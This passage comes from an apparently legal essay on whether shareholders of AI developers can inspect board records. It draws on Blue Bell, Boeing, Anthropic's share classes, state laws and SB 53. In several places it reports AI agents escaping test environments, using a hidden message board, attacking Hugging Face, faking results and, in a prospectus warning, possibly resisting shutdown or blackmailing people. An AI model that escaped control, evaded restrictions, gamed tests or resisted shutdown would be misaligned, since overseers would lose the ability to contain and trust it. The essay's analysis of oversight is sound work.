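The answers depend heavily on what counts as the first warning. Starting with the inspectors' concerns in 2009 would add two years to Blue Bell's total. Starting with the FAA's actions over removed parts would make the door-plug delay four to six years, though Boeing's directors may not have known what those actions concerned. The February 2022 report, by contrast, was about general manufacturing problems and would have given a reader no reason to think of door plugs.

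Most of the delay in each case came before the public harm. Blue Bell had about four years of warnings before the outbreak, and Marchand had the records within three years of it. Boeing's simulator test came six years before the first crash, and shareholders had records less than three years after that crash. In the door-plug case, almost two years passed between the February 2022 report and the accident, and shareholders had access to records no more than thirteen months after the accident. Faster inspection procedures would have shortened only the delay after the harm.

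Something went badly wrong in all three cases, so they are also weak evidence of how long warnings usually stay inside a company. Large manufacturers receive many warnings that come to nothing and never lead to a lawsuit.

Shareholders might also get fewer records today. In all three cases, they seem to have made their demands before the stricter inspection rules applied. The current list of records covers board minutes, so someone in Marchand's position could still discover that a board had never discussed food safety. But many of the Boeing reports were routine updates, and a company might now argue that it can withhold such reports if the directors merely listened to them.

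### Could anyone have asked earlier?

A shareholder who wanted Blue Bell's records in 2014 would have needed a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. The listeria tests were the best evidence, but they were internal. The inspectors' findings of 2009–2013 were more promising, because the public can often get such reports from the agencies that hold them, and an inspector's firsthand finding is stronger evidence than an untested accusation. If several reports had found serious violations, they might well have justified a narrow request for records of any board discussions of food safety.

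A shareholder who requested the minutes a year before the deaths could have learned that the board of an ice-cream company was not discussing contamination. There would still have been no loss to sue over, but the shareholder could have asked the directors to start discussing it. It is hard to see who would have made the request, though. Blue Bell was a private company with a dominant family, no public share price and few outside investors looking for bad news. Only an unusually curious shareholder would have asked for the inspection reports of a company that seemed to be doing well.

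Almost nothing about Boeing's software was public before the first crash, so a demand would probably have failed. Within weeks of the crash, by mid-November 2018, newspapers were reporting that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. A shareholder could have cited the crash and those reports to ask whether Boeing had misled pilots or regulators. A judge might have wanted more evidence, since the investigation had barely started, but this looks at least as strong as some of the evidence Delaware courts have accepted.

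A demand made after the first crash would probably have been too late anyway. The second crash came less than five months after the first, while the median inspection case in the study by Cox and colleagues took just over six months. A shareholder who served a demand in mid-November and had to go to court would probably still have been arguing about documents in March. Even if Boeing had handed over its board minutes immediately, the shareholder would have had a few weeks to persuade the directors to ground a plane that the company said was safe.

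The evidence before the door-plug accident was much better. In January 2021 Boeing accepted a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and promised to tighten its controls over airworthiness certificates and manufacturing records. That May it agreed to pay a civil penalty of up to about $27 million to settle with the FAA over its supervision of suppliers. In 2023 it publicly acknowledged defects in fuselages from Spirit. As with Facebook's privacy agreement, a promise to a regulator would have made later failures look more suspicious. Boeing could have replied to a demand in late 2023 that the penalties concerned old conduct and that a defective part does not prove that anyone broke the law, but the demand would have had a reasonable chance even without an accident.

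If the demand had succeeded, the shareholder would have found the same busy safety committee that Zurn found. An oversight suit would have been even weaker than the one Zurn dismissed, because Boeing had not yet suffered the loss. The accident made it much easier for the pension funds to argue for access to the records and gave them a large loss to sue over, but it did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

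The records could have been more useful outside court. By 2023 they described an inexperienced workforce, defective fuselages arriving from Spirit, extra repairs and false stamping of work as complete. All but the false stamping had a direct part in the accident, and the missing removal record was a failure closely related to it. A large pension fund could have taken the stamping figures to the directors and asked why three years of effort had produced no improvement, without needing a loss or proof of bad faith first. The directors might have ignored the question, and nothing in the records would have pointed to the plane in the accident, whose bolts were already missing by late 2023.

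## Which AI developers' shareholders can ask, and for which records

A pension fund could have asked for Boeing's board papers in 2023 because it owned shares in Boeing, a listed Delaware company. Someone who wants similar records from an AI developer may be unable to buy its shares, or another state's law may apply. The table covers the main American developers of advanced AI, and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors.

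| Company | State of incorporation | Listed or private | Public benefit corporation? | Who holds the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | Private | Yes | Its nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Listed since November 2026 | Yes | The public, founders, employees, Amazon and Alphabet |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Delaware | Listed | No | The public, with about half the votes held by two founders |
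| Meta | Delaware | Listed | No | The public, with Mark Zuckerberg in control of the votes |
| SpaceX (developer of Grok) | Texas | Listed since June 2026 | No | The public, with Elon Musk in control |
| Microsoft | Washington | Listed | No | The public, including many large funds |

OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Alphabet has been a Delaware company since 2015, as its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) shows. SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

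Owning shares in a company that has invested in an AI developer doesn't help much in getting the developer's records. A Microsoft shareholder can ask for Microsoft's records, under Washington law, but not for OpenAI's. The most useful document to request would be a paper on OpenAI's risks that Microsoft's directors had considered. Alphabet's shareholders are better placed because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright. But Alphabet's board also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing, so it probably hears less about any one model than the board of a company that makes little besides AI models.

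OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. This might make it easier to show possible wrongdoing. OpenAI's directors would arguably violate the certificate if they weighed the revenue from a launch against a danger that no law forbids, which Alphabet's directors may lawfully do. However, courts have issued very few rulings on public benefit corporations, and hardly any outsiders own OpenAI shares.

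### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anyone who buys a share can now demand to inspect company records, but a shareholder who wants them to investigate wrongdoing must still show a credible basis for suspecting it.

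The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes four other classes:

- **Class F** is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds it.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.
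- **Class N** has almost no voting rights. Its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Alphabet.
- **Class E** is for employees other than the founders. It carries votes on a few special matters and no right to any money.

An ordinary shareholder still has the right to inspect. Section 220 does not require voting shares, and the Rhode Island fund that won its case against Paramount owned only non-voting ones. Amazon and Alphabet could presumably serve demands too. Their stakes were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion at the offering price, so they could easily afford the lawyers. But they also sell Anthropic its computing power, and Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Because of these business ties, they may not be eager to look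 for reasons to delay a product.

The trust is better placed because it elects directors, who can examine records that shareholders cannot, including test results that never reached the board. The trust also owns shares, so it could probably make a demand itself, but going through those directors is simpler.

Anthropic's share structure makes the records less useful to a shareholder who obtains them. Shareholders can normally use what they find to propose a resolution or campaign for new directors. At Anthropic, the founders alone could defeat a resolution, and other shareholders could not replace the board, because the trust chooses most of it and the founders have most of the votes for the remaining seats. If the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, as The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains.

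The founders can lose control of their company. If fewer than three of them remain there for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This would slow any attempt to replace the board.

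### Limits on suing Anthropic

An investor or group that wants to sue to enforce the agreement governing Anthropic's trust must first hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, then keep that stake until the case ends (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). The founders' special share does not count towards the total. On a rough calculation, 10% would still have cost well over $50 billion at the offering price. Sharma stresses that the threshold applies only to enforcing the trust, so it does not stop someone with one share from inspecting records or bringing an ordinary oversight suit.

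Delaware also limits how far any company's charter can restrict such suits. A charter can require shareholders to bring derivative suits in Delaware, as those of listed companies often do, but it cannot prevent them from bringing claims in Delaware's courts that directors breached their duties. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that companies may send investors' own securities-fraud claims to private arbitration. Even on that argument, the statute protects shareholders' access to the courts for derivative suits.

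A Delaware-only clause can block some federal claims. Morris Nichols' *Forum Selection Provisions* (2024) describes a split between two federal appeals courts over derivative claims under a securities law that only federal courts can apply. The Seventh Circuit refused to let Boeing use its clause to stop such a claim over the 737 MAX crashes. The Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, enforced a similar clause at another company. The split matters little for an oversight claim, which arises under Delaware law.

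A listing may make derivative suits harder in another way. Since 2025 Delaware has presumed that a listed company's directors are independent if they meet the stock exchange's criteria and are not personally involved in the transaction at issue. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut that presumption. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, in *New Day, New Rules*, report that a Delaware judge applied it broadly in June 2026. Personal ties like those that cast doubt on one Blue Bell director's independence might not be enough to rebut it for the directors of a listed AI developer.

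### Signing the right away

Investors and employees of private companies may have given up their inspection rights by contract. Start-ups often put a waiver of Section 220 into the papers that employees sign to receive or exercise stock options, as the e-cigarette company Juul did. OpenAI has not published all its agreements with employees and investors, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its shareholders could still demand records.

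Delaware courts will not infer a waiver of the right to inspect records from vague wording, but they may well enforce a clear one. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court enforced an agreement in which professional investors had waived a different statutory right, the right to have a court value their shares after a merger. Those investors had lawyers and had negotiated the terms. An employee who had to accept a standard form would have a better argument against enforcement, but would have to pay a lawyer to make it.

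These waivers usually end when the company lists its shares, and people who buy shares on an exchange haven't signed one. Anthropic's listing therefore probably did more to help shareholders inspect records than any recent court ruling about AI.

Some people who think of themselves as shareholders in a private developer have no shareholder rights to waive. An employee with unexercised options does not yet own the shares. Someone who bought into a fund that holds OpenAI shares owns part of the fund, and only the fund can demand OpenAI's records.

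Large investors can negotiate for more information than the statute gives them. Start-ups commonly promise their main investors regular financial reports, and an investor could also ask for safety reports. An investor putting in several billion dollars would be more likely to get them by negotiating before signing than by asking a judge to order them later.

### Texas and Nevada

SpaceX's shareholders must request records under Texas law, which requires them to have held shares for at least six months or own at least 5% of the company. They must also have a proper purpose, as in Delaware. Someone who bought a smaller stake when SpaceX listed in June 2026 would have to wait until December.

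Texas tightened its rules in 2025. Emails, text messages and social media posts no longer count as company records unless they put a corporate action into effect. A listed company can also refuse a shareholder who wants the records for a pending lawsuit against it. The wording that covers the remaining records is looser than Delaware's closed list, so a shareholder might argue that it includes a formal test report.

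Texas and Delaware differ more on who can sue after a records request. Texas lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is $30 billion. Shareholders can pool their holdings, but only a handful of the world's largest funds could contribute much. Delaware has no equivalent rule for ordinary oversight suits.

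Nevada gives shareholders even less access to records. A shareholder who has held shares for six months, or who owns 5%, can see the charter, the bylaws and the list of shareholders. Only holders of at least 15% can inspect the financial records, and a company that files the usual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't have to let them. The statute contains no general right to board minutes, which were the main evidence in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases. xAI, which first developed Grok, started out as a Nevada company before it became part of SpaceX.

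A Delaware developer could move to either state. The Legal 500 notes that Atlas, an energy company, asked its shareholders in October 2026 to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, partly because of the risk of lawsuits. Meta's shareholders could not stop a similar move if Zuckerberg wanted it. Anthropic's founders would first need the agreement of the board, and the trust chooses most of its directors.

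### What a Delaware company can hold back

At a developer incorporated in Delaware, the March 2025 amendment determines which records a shareholder sees if their request succeeds. The amendment looks likely to last. Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law containing it, although Micheletti and colleagues point out that nobody in that case had challenged the inspection rules.

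The closed list consists mostly of board papers, formal company documents and accounts. The company may black out any part of a listed record that does not relate specifically to the shareholder's purpose. If a shareholder asks about a test in which a model tried to copy itself to another computer, the company can produce only the paragraphs of the minutes that mention the test and black out the rest. The company can also object that a request about "AI safety" in general is too vague.

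This also affects shareholders who want to show, as Marchand did, that a board never discussed a danger. A shareholder today might receive page after page of redacted text. Those pages would still be useful, because the company would in effect be conceding that the redacted text did not concern safety, but the shareholder could not verify that.

The company may also place reasonable restrictions on how shareholders use and share what they see. Some restrictions would be hard to oppose at an AI developer, because a report on how a model helped testers plan a cyberattack could help an attacker. But those restrictions might also prevent shareholders from warning other investors about the danger.

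The early rulings are only a rough guide to how judges will treat requests for more records. Unation's shareholder won after the company defaulted. The Dayforce ruling, which denied shareholders informal messages, is a better guide because both sides argued that case. A shareholder who asks for the messages engineers exchanged after a worrying test should expect a similar ruling.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

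Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives real help with making a dangerous virus in 3 out of 100 trials, and writes a forty-page report. Her manager summarizes it in one slide that describes the risk as low. A committee of directors looks at the slide, asks a question and takes no action. A shareholder with a credible basis can get the committee's minutes, which may contain a single sentence about the discussion. It is doubtful that the shareholder can get the slide, because the list covers materials given to directors in connection with an action they took. The list does not cover the engineer's report.

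If the committee had relied on the slide when it voted to release the model, the slide would be on the list, and so would the full report if the manager had attached it. What shareholders can learn about a catastrophic risk therefore depends heavily on who makes the final decision about it and what they read beforehand.

Different people at Anthropic handle different safety reviews. Before each release, a specialist team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, are adequate. Sharma explains that a Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers'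 systems already pose.

A shareholder should be able to obtain a Risk Report that the board has approved, including anything Anthropic left out of a public version, although the company could still black out unrelated parts. If the two executives make the decision alone, the shareholder might not be able to obtain the same report. Papers that go only to the trust are probably unavailable too, because the trust is neither the board nor one of its committees. Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, but a briefing to that committee that leads to no decision raises the same problem as the slide.

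A developer could change this without any new law. Its board could require a committee vote before every major release and have managers give the committee the full test results, including the engineers' conclusions and any dissent. Shareholders could press for such a rule in a settlement, as Boeing's shareholders pressed for directors with safety experience. The rule would also help directors by making it harder for them to approve a release without seeing the evidence.

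It might also make some managers more careful about what they write down. If company lawyers know that shareholders can inspect whatever the board sees before a vote, they may advise managers to send the board less, or to brief it orally. The threat of an oversight suit encourages fuller records, since Marchand's suit survived the motion to dismiss partly because Blue Bell's minutes did not mention the listeria reports. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, but a director who wants protection has good reason to insist on reading the report.

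Without such a rule, the shareholder has to use the exception for records outside the list. The strongest case would probably combine board minutes that describe a test as reassuring with a former employee's statement that the written results were alarming and that managers had kept them from the directors. The minutes alone could not show which account was true, and the shareholder could identify the written results as the document that would. That might amount to clear and convincing evidence of a compelling need, but only a shareholder who already knew the written results existed could present it.

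## Whether near misses and public warnings are enough

A shareholder who suspects that an AI developer's managers have buried an alarming test result needs evidence, and developers published a good deal of it in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Anthropic also warned investors that its technology might threaten humanity. The break-ins were near misses, which expose a serious danger but cause little or none of the possible harm. If a shareholder can get board papers by citing a near miss, shareholders don't have to wait for a catastrophe to learn what developers know about catastrophic risk.

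### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. They escaped and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents took part in the attack. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

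OpenAI published a 37-page report in August. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research released their own 91-page analysis the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported. Three investigators had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A shareholder would be most interested in what OpenAI's staff knew before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two missed chances to stop the agents. First, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board. About a month later, on June 27, a monitoring alert concerned the same board, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have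 triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

An inspection under Section 220 would probably have produced less than this, because an alert that reaches only the staff on call won't appear in the board's papers. A shareholder would now want the minutes mainly to find out whether any of these warnings reached the directors before July.

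Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Directors could cite that count as evidence that an escape can happen at a well-run company, but a shareholder could use it to argue that every board in the industry should have been asking about escapes by now.

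### State investigations and employees' warnings

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

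An OpenAI spokesman responded to these allegations by saying that Bonta had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes the last point, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

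Alabama's attorney general has also served a subpoena. The Pennsylvania attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that accuses the company of failing to test its technology responsibly. If these officials obtain internal documents and use them in court, shareholders can cite the results, as the Amazon shareholder did with the FTC's case.

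Bonta's complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is alarming coming from insiders, but they are making a prediction about the technology, not accusing a particular manager or director of wrongdoing. A researcher who resigns in protest may not be accusing anyone either. Giving up a well-paid job is a sign of sincerity, but a judge will want to know what the researcher saw. A former employee who says that managers ignored a particular test result in March is a much better witness for a shareholder than ten who think the company is moving too fast.

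### What a company's own warning proves

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page prospectus to risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that models might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to avoid being replaced or switched off, and that criminals might use them to develop weapons. If models helped to build their successors, it said, flaws could pass from one to the next, and new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate. The company also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

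A company can publish this warning without giving its shareholders a reason to inspect its records, because federal rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe its main risks. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk it left out, so companies tend to list everything. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. If the technology were dangerous, even directors who did everything right would have to approve the warning.

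The warning also makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the danger, since investors could read about it before they bought shares. If judges treated such warnings as evidence of wrongdoing, a developer could protect its records by saying less about the danger.

A shareholder might argue that selling a technology with such risks is itself mismanagement. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. But a Delaware judge would probably see that argument as a criticism of the company's strategy, which shareholders knew about when they invested.

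The warning is more useful alongside other evidence. Directors who signed a prospectus describing a threat to humanity can hardly claim later that they thought the subject too minor for a board meeting. A warning can also be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic told investors that its models could gain access to outside systems without a user wanting them to, but it had already disclosed its own break-ins in July, so it would be difficult to accuse the company of misleading investors in this way.

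### Laws that turn a safety failure into a breach

Dangerous conduct is much better evidence of wrongdoing if a law forbids it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American statute aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. It covers anyone who develops a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

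These large developers must write and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the bill sets no particular standard for managing them. But Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* points out that the developer must also implement and comply with its framework. In effect, each company writes its own safety rules and the state can penalise it for breaking them, so a developer that promises very little has few rules it could be penalised for breaking.

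The framework must also describe the company's internal governance. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a committee of directors will review dangerous test results before every release. If the committee stops meeting and releases continue, the company has broken the law because its own directors failed to hold the reviews, which gives shareholders a very clear link between the breach and the board.

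Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists among these incidents a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's safety controls. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI, however, thinks it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California to extend its law, SB 53, to serious incidents during training and testing.

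New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules about frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the danger itself. It requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to test them and reduce any "systemic risks" they find, meaning risks of large-scale damage.

| Law | In force | Main duties | What a board might be suspected of ignoring |
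|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Breaches of the framework, unreported incidents, false statements about safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | The same, and slow reporting |
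| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | Risks that tests revealed and managers did not reduce |

California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, which is large enough to interest a shareholder's lawyer. But the European law largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to a danger in an unreleased model.

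Directors also have some protection when it is unclear whether a law applies. Illumina, a biotechnology company, completed a takeover despite a European order to wait. Its shareholders later sued the directors over a fine of about €432 million and $3.09 billion in other costs. By then the European Court of Justice had ruled that the European Commission had no jurisdiction, and the Commission had withdrawn the fine. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026), the judge held that a company cannot break a law that does not apply to it. He also found that the directors had taken extensive legal advice and made a business judgment about an uncertain risk.

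An AI developer's directors could make the same argument about an unreported escape. If the company's lawyers advised them that SB 53 did not require a report, the directors did not knowingly break the law, even if a court later reads the statute differently.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts from public records requests the incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments that the state receives. Shareholders therefore can't look them up as they might have looked up inspectors' reports on Blue Bell.

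SB 53 may be more helpful inside the company. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors will find it harder to claim ignorance of a warning reported this way. The law also protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting such risks, which should make whistleblowers somewhat less rare.

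### Three invented demands

Suppose a pension fund owns shares in a listed Delaware AI developer and wants to know what the directors have heard about losing control of its models. The three demands below are invented, and the results are predictions based on how Delaware courts have applied the credible-basis test.

The fund cites only the prospectus, quoting the company's warning about existential risk, and asks for all board papers on the subject since 2024. The company replies that the warning is about the future and contains no allegation of wrongdoing.

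The fund would almost certainly lose. Its position is similar to that of Seinfeld, who had a large number but no evidence of anything improper behind it. A survey of scientists who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would not help much, because it would add evidence of danger but not of wrongdoing. A demand for every paper on existential risk also invites the objection that it is too broad.

The fund would have a stronger case if it found a contradiction. For example, the company might have told investors that a board committee reviews every major release, while a former employee says the committee received nothing about the last two. That would probably be enough for a narrow inspection, though mostly because of the employee's statement.

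The fund cites a published incident report. The developer has admitted that its staff saw agents escape from a test in May, let testing continue after an alert in June, and learned in July that the agents had attacked another company. The fund asks for board minutes from May to August that mention the escapes, and for any papers the directors used when deciding whether to stop testing.

The fund would probably win here, though a judge could reasonably disagree. The company cannot dismiss its own report as rumor. The fund needs to show only possible mismanagement, and the company has already admitted that it missed warnings. The evidence would be stronger if the company had earlier assured the public that it monitored such tests constantly, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did.

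The company's best reply is that a few employees made a mistake that was understandable at the time, and that nothing suggests directors or senior officers were involved. But if a serious alert could go no higher than the staff on call, the company may have had no proper system for telling the board about such alerts. The Delaware Supreme Court allows shareholders to rely on logic as well as documents, and this is a fair inference. Citing a state lawsuit would also help shareholders, especially once a judge had allowed it to proceed.

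If the minutes for May and June do not mention the escapes, the fund has evidence similar to what Marchand found at Blue Bell. If they show that the directors discussed containment at every meeting and approved money for improvements, the fund may have to accept that the board was trying. Either way, the fund has learned something about a potentially catastrophic risk after a much less serious incident.

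California sues the developer under SB 53, and a judge finds that the developer released a model without running a test that its own framework required. The developer pays a $1 million penalty. The fund cites this finding when it asks for the minutes and papers of any board meeting that considered the release or the framework.

The fund would very likely succeed if its demand took the right form. The finding establishes that the company broke the law, which is more than the credible-basis standard requires, and the fund doesn't need to show that anyone was hurt. The company might still argue about how many records the fund needs. A settlement in which the company admitted nothing would be weaker evidence, but probably enough alongside public documents showing that the company had skipped the test.

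Suing the directors afterwards would be harder, because the fund would have to show that they knew about the missing test and consciously did nothing. A $1 million penalty is also a small loss to sue over. A law firm that takes a fifth of any recovery would get at most $200,000, which might not cover its costs. The lawsuit makes financial sense only if the company also lost something much more valuable because of the breach, such as a major customer or the right to sell the model.

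Shareholders may not need to wait for the regulator, because the safety framework and the safety report on each new model are public and anyone can compare them. A watchdog group made a similar comparison in February 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it was complying with the law, and that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

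A fund that made the same comparison could ask for records without waiting for an accident, a leak or a government lawsuit. It would have a good chance if the framework clearly required a test and the safety report showed that the company had not done it. If the two sides read an ambiguous sentence differently, as they may have in OpenAI's case, a judge might see an honest disagreement about wording. Still, this looks like the most promising way to ask early, because it relies on public evidence that the company failed to follow its own rules.

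### What shareholders have filed

Courts have had little chance to test this. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May that no Delaware court had yet ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, also found no final Delaware decision applying oversight duties to AI governance failures. In a second Law360 article, on using Section 220 in suits that accuse companies of exaggerating their use of AI, the firm called the credible-basis threshold "famously low".

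At least one shareholder has sued an AI company for records, but not over safety. In February 2026 an investor in Airship, which makes AI communication tools, sued in Delaware for financial and board records that he said he needed to value his shares (Rutz 2026, *Stockholder Sues AI Firm Airship In Del. For Books, Records*).

A derivative suit against Alphabet's board is closer to an oversight case. Eslinger (2026) reported on November 12 that the complaint, filed in a California federal court, accuses the directors of ignoring red flags that the company was training AI models unlawfully on creative works, images and recordings of people's voices. It refers to a costly "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data. This fits how oversight suits work, because copyright owners can sue Alphabet and cost it money now, so shareholders have both an alleged legal wrong and a loss,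 which they lack when the concern is that a model might someday help somebody make a weapon.

If Bonta wins against OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack could eventually establish both a legal violation and a large financial loss without any catastrophe. But few outsiders own OpenAI's shares, and those who do may have signed away their right to inspect its records. They would also have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

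### Are boards already exposed?

Some lawyers think that directors of AI companies already face a serious risk of oversight suits. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues this about companies that let AI systems improve themselves with little human approval. If such a system can rewrite its own code and erase the record of its changes, managers cannot check what it did, and the board cannot rely on them to report problems. *The Ungovernable Machine* also argues that a company that skips expensive monitoring does so deliberately, which makes bad faith easier to prove. For developers covered by SB 53, controlling these systems is also a matter of legal compliance, so directors cannot treat it purely as a business risk, as SolarWinds' directors did with cybersecurity.

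The argument is persuasive about what boards ought to do, but its author concedes that directors who fall short may not be liable. Managers may have chosen to skip the monitoring without telling the directors, and failing to file a report under SB 53 does not by itself prove the directors' bad faith. The author thinks a board has a bad-faith problem if it ignored SB 53 duties it had heard about, but a governance problem if it never heard about them. This gives directors an incentive not to ask, although SB 53's quarterly reports of employees' concerns make it harder for them to remain ignorant.

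*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, goes further and suggests that directors could be liable even if no statute applies. In the SolarWinds ruling, Judge Glasscock left open the possibility that ignoring a business risk might be enough in an extreme hypothetical case, and the essay presents AI as a plausible example. If any lawful product qualifies, one whose maker warns of human extinction seems a good candidate, but no Delaware court has yet found such a case.

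The 2026 Boeing decision, however, suggests that general warnings are not enough. Judge Zurn, who heard the case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized" (Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*). Most warnings about AI are general in this sense. If a developer's model helped someone release a virus, evidence that the directors had heard about agents escaping from tests would not show that they had ignored a warning about viruses. Zurn reasoned similarly about debris left inside Boeing's planes. Directors of a developer with an active safety committee could also produce minutes like those that protected Boeing's board.

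Both views can be right, since the Stanford post is mainly about boards that receive no reports and Zurn judged a board that received many. The leading developers probably have more to gain from the Boeing ruling. Anthropic already has a board committee on safety and risk, and competent lawyers will now advise other developers to set one up and keep good minutes. But the ruling concerned directors' liability and does not prevent a shareholder with a credible basis from asking for those minutes.

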